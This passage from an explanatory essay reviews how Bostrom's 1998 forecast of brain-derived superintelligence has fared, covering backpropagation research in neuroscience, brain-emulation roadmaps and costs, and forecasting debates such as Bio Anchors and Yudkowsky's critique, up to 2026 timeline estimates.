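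Developers then train the model further with rewards for good answers, based on human ratings or automatic checks. Rewarding a whole answer resembles the reward-based learning that Bostrom expected to find in the brain, but backpropagation still determines how each connection changes. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly describes backpropagation's power as "essentially an open-and-shut case", because no other learning rule has produced comparable results.

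By late 2026, systems trained this way often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859.

### How much of this came from neuroscience

AI owes some of its basic ideas to brain research. The artificial neuron began in 1943 as a simplified model of a nerve cell. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They found cells that respond to an edge in one position and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into an artificial network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained similar networks, called convolutional networks, with backpropagation in 1989. AlexNet was a larger network of this kind.

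Demis Hassabis and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience had influenced AI. Their examples include reward learning, which grew out of research on animal conditioning, and replay, in which a program stores past experiences and learns from them again later. The hippocampus does something similar when it reactivates recent experiences during rest. DeepMind, the company Hassabis co-founded, used replay in a network that learned to play Atari games.

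Most of these ideas were already in AI when Bostrom wrote. Even replay had appeared in a reward-learning program by 1992. More recent progress has drawn much less on neuroscience. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main steps towards current language models as neural networks, networks with several layers, modern deep learning, the transformer, training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning. None of the steps after 1997 depended on a newly discovered principle of the brain. The neuroscience Bostrom expected by 2012 therefore contributed little to the software that succeeded.

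On a more favourable reading, Bostrom described the successful approach in outline but was wrong about where its parts would come from. A transformer repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times, starts with random connection strengths and acquires its knowledge from data through a general learning rule. This is much closer to his bottom-up approach than to CYC's hand-entered facts. It also supports his view that a machine does not need a separate inborn design for every mental ability.

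But this reading does not support his predicted date, which depended on how fast neuroscience would advance. Language models also don't learn quite as he imagined. They get most of their knowledge from text rather than from interacting with adults and objects, and they are trained on many thousands of times more words than a child hears.

### Does the brain use something like backpropagation?

The success of backpropagation has led neuroscientists to look for it in the brain. A neuron sends its signals in one direction along its fibre, so an error needs some other route back to the synapses that caused it. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Axios that the experimental evidence was "thin" (*Looking to AI to understand how we learn*, 2019).

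O'Reilly argues that the cortex learns from changes in its activity over time instead of separate error signals. On his account, the cortex first predicts what will happen and then receives the outcome within about a fifth of a second. Because its areas excite one another, the outcome changes activity throughout the network, and the change in each neuron's activity approximates the error that backpropagation would calculate.

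He cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) that stimulated the neurons on both sides of a synapse for two consecutive periods, each a tenth of a second long. The synapse strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses per second and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. Steady stimulation at 50 produced no net change, although a simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening in that case. The result fits O'Reilly's theory, but the experimenters imposed these patterns on tissue in a dish and did not show that a working cortex sends the right error signal to each neuron.

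*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* addresses that question more directly. In this study, the activity of selected neurons controlled the angle of a stimulus, which mice had to bring to a target. The researchers found that signals in a neuron's input branches depended on whether that neuron helped or hindered the task. A single signal of success or failure, broadcast across the brain, would have been the same for every neuron. Backpropagation needs error signals specific to each neuron, but other learning rules could use them too.

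In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative in which the brain first settles into the pattern of activity it should have produced and only then changes its connections to preserve that pattern. In a 2025 conference abstract, de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues compared backpropagation with another rival theory and wrote that neither had decisive biological evidence. Ellenberger's team is looking for signs of its own newer model in brain recordings, according to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* (2026).

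If O'Reilly is right, Bostrom was too quick to dismiss backpropagation as unlike the brain. But engineers still made the algorithm work before neuroscientists looked for it in the brain, the opposite of the order Bostrom expected.

### What a video-game chip suggests about brain data

Bostrom hoped that better instruments would speed up the discovery of the brain's principles. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more data would be enough by applying neuroscience's methods to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, running the start of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the complete wiring and the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

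In one test, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of a few hundred more stopped some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need at that point and another does not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

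Other methods also gave misleading or incomplete results. The activity of five transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. A statistical analysis of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory but did not reveal how the chip carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure without explaining how the processor works.

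The comparison is limited because brains and chips differ in many ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that simpler tasks, such as repeating one arithmetic operation, might have made the damage tests more informative. The chip also has no learning rule to discover, and Bostrom wanted the brain's learning rules rather than a full account of its computations. Still, the study shows that better recordings need not reveal principles quickly, because researchers also need a good hypothesis to test. Jonas and Kording thought somebody might guess the right model if the brain is simple, but that guessing might never succeed if it is not.

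### Researchers who still look to the brain

Some researchers still expect the brain to provide a better algorithm. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms at the research organisation Astera, makes an argument close to Bostrom's in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks the cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that human achievements prove what it can do. Nobody has worked out how it operates, and he calls the simulations built on existing theories "unimpressive toy models". He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, but that the undiscovered algorithm could be trained and run at human level on a single gaming graphics chip. He estimates that once the algorithm began to look impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. Byrnes considers this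 dangerous and hopes nobody finds the algorithm before there is a good plan for making it safe.

The Thousand Brains Project is trying to build such a system. Its founder, Jeff Hawkins, and colleagues believe that the cortex consists of many copies of a module that learns by sensing and moving. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes software called Monty that follows this design and is meant to learn quickly and continually, which current AI does poorly. In the first quarter of 2026, the project built a prototype link to a physics simulator and improved how Monty represents objects made of parts. At a question session in December 2025, people were still asking whether the approach would scale and how it would extend to planning and abstract thought.

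The main objection is that no brain-derived system has come close to matching language models, despite decades of work. If a much better algorithm existed, somebody should have found it by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can be hard to find, and gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had resisted great effort. Its recent proof fits his point that a long failure does not show that a problem is unsolvable. But AI contributed to the proof, which makes it less plausible that language models will be only an ordinary research tool, like a search engine, in discovering any new algorithm. If they can do much of the research themselves, they may find the algorithm before neuroscientists do, or make it unnecessary.

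Brain research may still help fix particular weaknesses in AI. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) compares language models to a neocortex without a hippocampus, because they learn slowly during training but do not keep learning from each conversation. A remedy modelled on the hippocampus would give neuroscience a role in future AI, though a much smaller one than Bostrom proposed.

### Where the 2033 date stands now

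Current forecasts make superintelligence by 2033, Bostrom's deadline, look more likely than he thought in 2008, when he gave it less than an even chance. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). By 10 November the group had changed its mind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but he required an intellect much smarter than the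 best humans.

The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate would be unsurprising. The forecasters also warn that they wrote their update quickly and that it may contain errors. In 2025, Byrnes, who expects a new kind of algorithm, gave a range of "probably 5–25 years", or 2030 to 2050, which puts 2033 near the early end.

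A slowdown has also become plausible. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Even with a five-year delay, the AI Futures Project's forecast would have a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2032. Superintelligence would then have to follow within about a year to meet Bostrom's date.

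## Brain emulation and computing-power forecasts after 1998

Bostrom continued to recommend the brain as a guide to AI in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, published in a journal in 2003, and in his 2014 article. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil also forecast computing power and expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain. Other researchers kept only part of the argument. Some proposed copying a brain in detail, which would require much less understanding of how it works. Others still compared computers with brains but expected training, not neuroscience, to produce the software.

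Bostrom co-wrote the best-known study of brain emulation. His influence on computing-power forecasts is harder to show, and Carlsmith credits the classic ones to Moravec and Kurzweil, not to him.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom called uploading, which means copying a particular brain into a computer, "an extreme version of the bottom-up method". He hoped that Blue Brain, a new Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, would help set an upper bound on the computing power required. In 2015, the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. Its founder, Henry Markram, also launched the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. Markram had hoped to simulate an entire human brain, but the project mainly produced brain atlases, software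 and a shared research platform, EBRAINS.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps for emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford the previous year. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, use the images to build a software model of its parts, and run the model on a large computer. An emulation has to reproduce the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour, while a simulation may reproduce only the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent one, while an emulation of the person would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

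Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. They would need only a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This avoids the search for general principles that Bostrom proposed in 1998, but engineers would still need the brain's learning rules, because an emulation that could not change its synapses could not form lasting memories. They would have to know all the different ways real synapses change, whereas engineers following the 1998 proposal could hope to manage with two or three simplified rules.

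### The computing power that each level of detail needs

The plan also assumes that an emulation can leave out some of the brain's physical detail. A programmer can imitate an old computer by copying its logical operations and ignoring the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in the currents do not affect the logic. If tiny molecular events keep altering the brain's behaviour in ways that a simpler model cannot capture, emulation will fail.

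Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum effects. Some appear below, each with the year when the pair expected $1 million to buy enough computing power.

| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Relative to Bostrom's 10^17 | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | One hundredth | 2008–2023 |
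| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 10 times | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Electrical activity in separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 100,000 times | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | As above, plus the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 100 million times | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | As above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 1 billion times | 2048–2093 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^26 times | 2111–2201 |

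The earlier dates assume that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers. The later dates assume tenfold growth every 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers. A budget of $1 billion would make the earlier dates about 11 years sooner and the later dates about 19 years sooner. The level 4 figure may be slightly low, because 10^15 connections with 10 operations each and 1,000 time steps a second, the listed inputs, give 10^19.

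In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. These levels require from ten times to a hundred million times the computing power of Bostrom's upper estimate from 1998. The roadmap cites that estimate and classifies it as level 5, even though its own figure for level 5 is 10^22. The numbers differ because Bostrom counted the information in the signals that cross synapses, while a level 5 emulation has to calculate the electrical events that produce those signals, in about 10^15 compartments, 10,000 times a second.

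LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of November 2026 at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nominally exceeds the requirement for level 4. Level 5 would take about 4,500 such machines, or roughly two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of the AI computing power installed worldwide. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. They expected the main obstacles to be computing power and the money for large scanning facilities.

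### Sandberg's simulation of possible futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn the roadmap into a forecast. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, choosing values at random for five uncertain quantities:

1. The level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models and usually within about one level of them.
2. The budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion.
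3. The future price of computing power, using curves that fit past data but eventually level off.
4. The date when scanning succeeds. Serious work starts at some point within 30 years and typically takes another 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
5. The date when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model. This clock starts at the same time as the scanning work, but the standard deviation is 30 years.

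An emulation becomes possible when the last requirement is met. For example, if the hardware were ready in 2050, the scanning in 2035 and the neuroscience in 2061, emulation would become possible in 2061.

In the model's futures where emulation happens, the median date is 2064, with a quarter of the dates before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of these futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In the other 20% of futures, computers never become powerful enough, so the model's overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%.

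The results depend heavily on the inputs. With a different set of historical computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of futures without enough computing power rose from 20% to 51%. Among the successful futures, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51%, while hardware fell to 32%. Sandberg acknowledged that the inputs were largely his own guesses.

Sandberg considered the neuroscience the hardest part to predict. Forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, but he thought nobody could tell which projects were similar until researchers knew more about the problem. Bostrom's fifteen-year guess had the same weakness, though Sandberg's model at least represents the uncertainty as a wide range of dates.

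### What researchers have emulated so far

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. The obvious candidate was *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers had published its wiring diagram in 1986. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models that connect the worm's nervous system to a simulated body reproduce some of its basic behaviours, but nobody has yet built a complete and faithful emulation. Even the best recordings capture only about half the worm's neurons at once, and Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), notes that the share falls below a third when the worm can move freely.

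Researchers have also mapped the entire brain of the adult fruit fly. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used the wiring of its roughly 140,000 neurons to build a model. When the group fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. But most of its neurons were silent during the test, and it could not fly, learn or court a mate.

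In mice, the largest detailed reconstruction covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for errors.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as the human brain has. They used 14,000 graphics chips, and simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons explains that they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. MRI scans are far too coarse to show individual cells. The experiment showed that computers can handle a network of this size, but it did not copy a particular person's brain.

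### Why data has become the main limit

Adjusted for inflation, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that checking the computer's tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron. For a whole-brain map to cost $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. A Google program called PATHFINDER recently cut the human checking time by a factor of about 80, which makes these targets more plausible.

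A wiring map alone does not determine how a brain behaves. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out that two synapses can look alike but act differently, depending on their molecules and on the neuron around them. Recording the brain's activity does not solve the problem by itself, because many combinations of synaptic strengths and other settings can produce the same activity.

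Kording and colleagues propose to measure how neurons respond to controlled stimulation, examine the structure and molecules of the same tissue, and train a model to predict the neurons' responses from that structure and those molecules. Researchers could then apply the model to brains that have been scanned but never recorded. The paired data needed for training does not yet exist in standard form. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where scientists can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. They write that if the method fails even there, the programme fails.

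Hardware still matters for large brains, but moving data is a bigger problem than processing speed. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times Bostrom's upper estimate, and one to three million gigabytes of memory. It would run on about 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data. The roadmap's emphasis on computing power looks misplaced now, since 1980s hardware could have run simple models of the worm's neurons, and researchers still lack the measurements to set the models' parameters correctly.

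### Human emulation will probably come after superhuman AI

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If that works, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse emulation could take 10 years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and that either could cost ten times as much. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not preserve anyone's personality or memories.

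These dates are much later than current forecasts for AI. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two decades before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Brain emulation is also a far smaller field than AI. The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

Advanced AI could speed up emulation, particularly by tracing neurons in images and designing experiments. Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process, because people or robots would still have to preserve, stain and image real tissue, and chemical reactions take time. Detailed scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't go back for a measurement they had missed and would want to test the whole procedure on mice first. A very capable AI might shorten all this to a few years, but emulation would then be a product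 of superhuman AI rather than a route to it.

### Forecasting AI from the cost of training

The most influential forecast of the other kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, in 2020. Moravec and Bostrom had asked how much computing power it takes to run a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a neural network to do what a brain can do. Her method, known as Bio Anchors, has four main steps:

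1. Estimate how large a network would have to be to match the human brain.
2. Estimate how many examples it would need to learn from.
3. Use both numbers to calculate the total computation for training.
4. Project when somebody could afford that much, as budgets grow, chips get cheaper and better algorithms reduce the amount required.

Biology gives a rough estimate of the network's size, and training determines the rest. Nobody has to discover the brain's learning rules or initial architecture, the two things Bostrom wanted from neuroscience.

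Cotra combined several estimates of the computation required because the amount was so uncertain. Some depended on whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years, since longer tasks require more computation per training example. The highest estimate, about 10^45 operations, was based on the activity of every animal brain in evolutionary history. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the Astral Codex Ten review *Biological Anchors*.

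### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected all such forecasts, from Moravec's onwards. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good data only on the first. The required computing power falls as knowledge improves, and forecasters cannot infer from the brain how fast it will fall.

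Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, so the brain's requirements are a poor guide to an AI's. He expected developers to find a method that needed less computation and that Cotra had not imagined.

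Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed developers would use the methods of 2020. If they can afford one expensive route by a certain year, they may well have found a cheaper one by then. The calculation therefore gives a rough latest date, an interpretation he also defended in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. This answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism, provided that the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a larger version of GPT-3 would not get much beyond GPT-3's level. Networks of the same general kind have since gone far beyond that level, though developers have changed the training methods as well as the size.

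Karnofsky also defended Moravec. Yudkowsky had treated Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a failed prediction of human-level AI around 2010. Karnofsky thought that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive at a time when most people did not expect such AI at all. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, others doubted that Moravec had made this prediction. Paul Christiano quoted a passage only about hardware, in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have as much by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass humans in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

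Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that computing power deserves the most attention because it has grown far more than the number of people working on AI. Christiano used chess to compare the importance of hardware and algorithms. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, winning would have cost less than a thousandth as much. Hardware looks far more important by this comparison, but Christiano added that the old algorithms could hardly have reached the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware, which makes algorithms look more important. The value of a better algorithm therefore depends on how difficult the goal is.

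### The error in Cotra's forecast

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) shows that the same problem explains most of Cotra's error. In her main source on algorithms, the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 image-recognition results had halved about every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower and assumed a halving every two to three years, or an improvement of about 30% a year. But matching AlexNet had become an easy goal, with few large savings left to find. For the most advanced AI, algorithms became about three times as efficient every year.

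Alexander took the newer figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a later version of Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. A simplified calculation shows how much each correction matters. It assumes that growth stays constant and that transformative AI requires 10^12 times the effective computation available in 2020, where "effective" includes the benefit of better algorithms.

| Assumptions | Growth in computation per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Combined growth | Years needed |
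|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Correct computation only | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Correct algorithms only | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Correct both | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting only the algorithms makes the date nine years earlier, compared with four years for correcting only the computation. Cotra's full model is more complicated, so these dates do not match hers. When Crox put the new figures into the later version, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

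Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before the 2050s, but that the new kind of AI he anticipated had not appeared by February 2026. Progress came mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky was also right that knowledge is harder to forecast than hardware. Bostrom and Cotra both made their largest errors in forecasting knowledge, with Bostrom overestimating how fast neuroscience would advance and Cotra underestimating how fast algorithms would improve.

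Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, but she entered it as a single rate rather than a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that fixed values like this made the forecast overconfident. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones that many forecasters, by the beginning of 2026, considered most likely.
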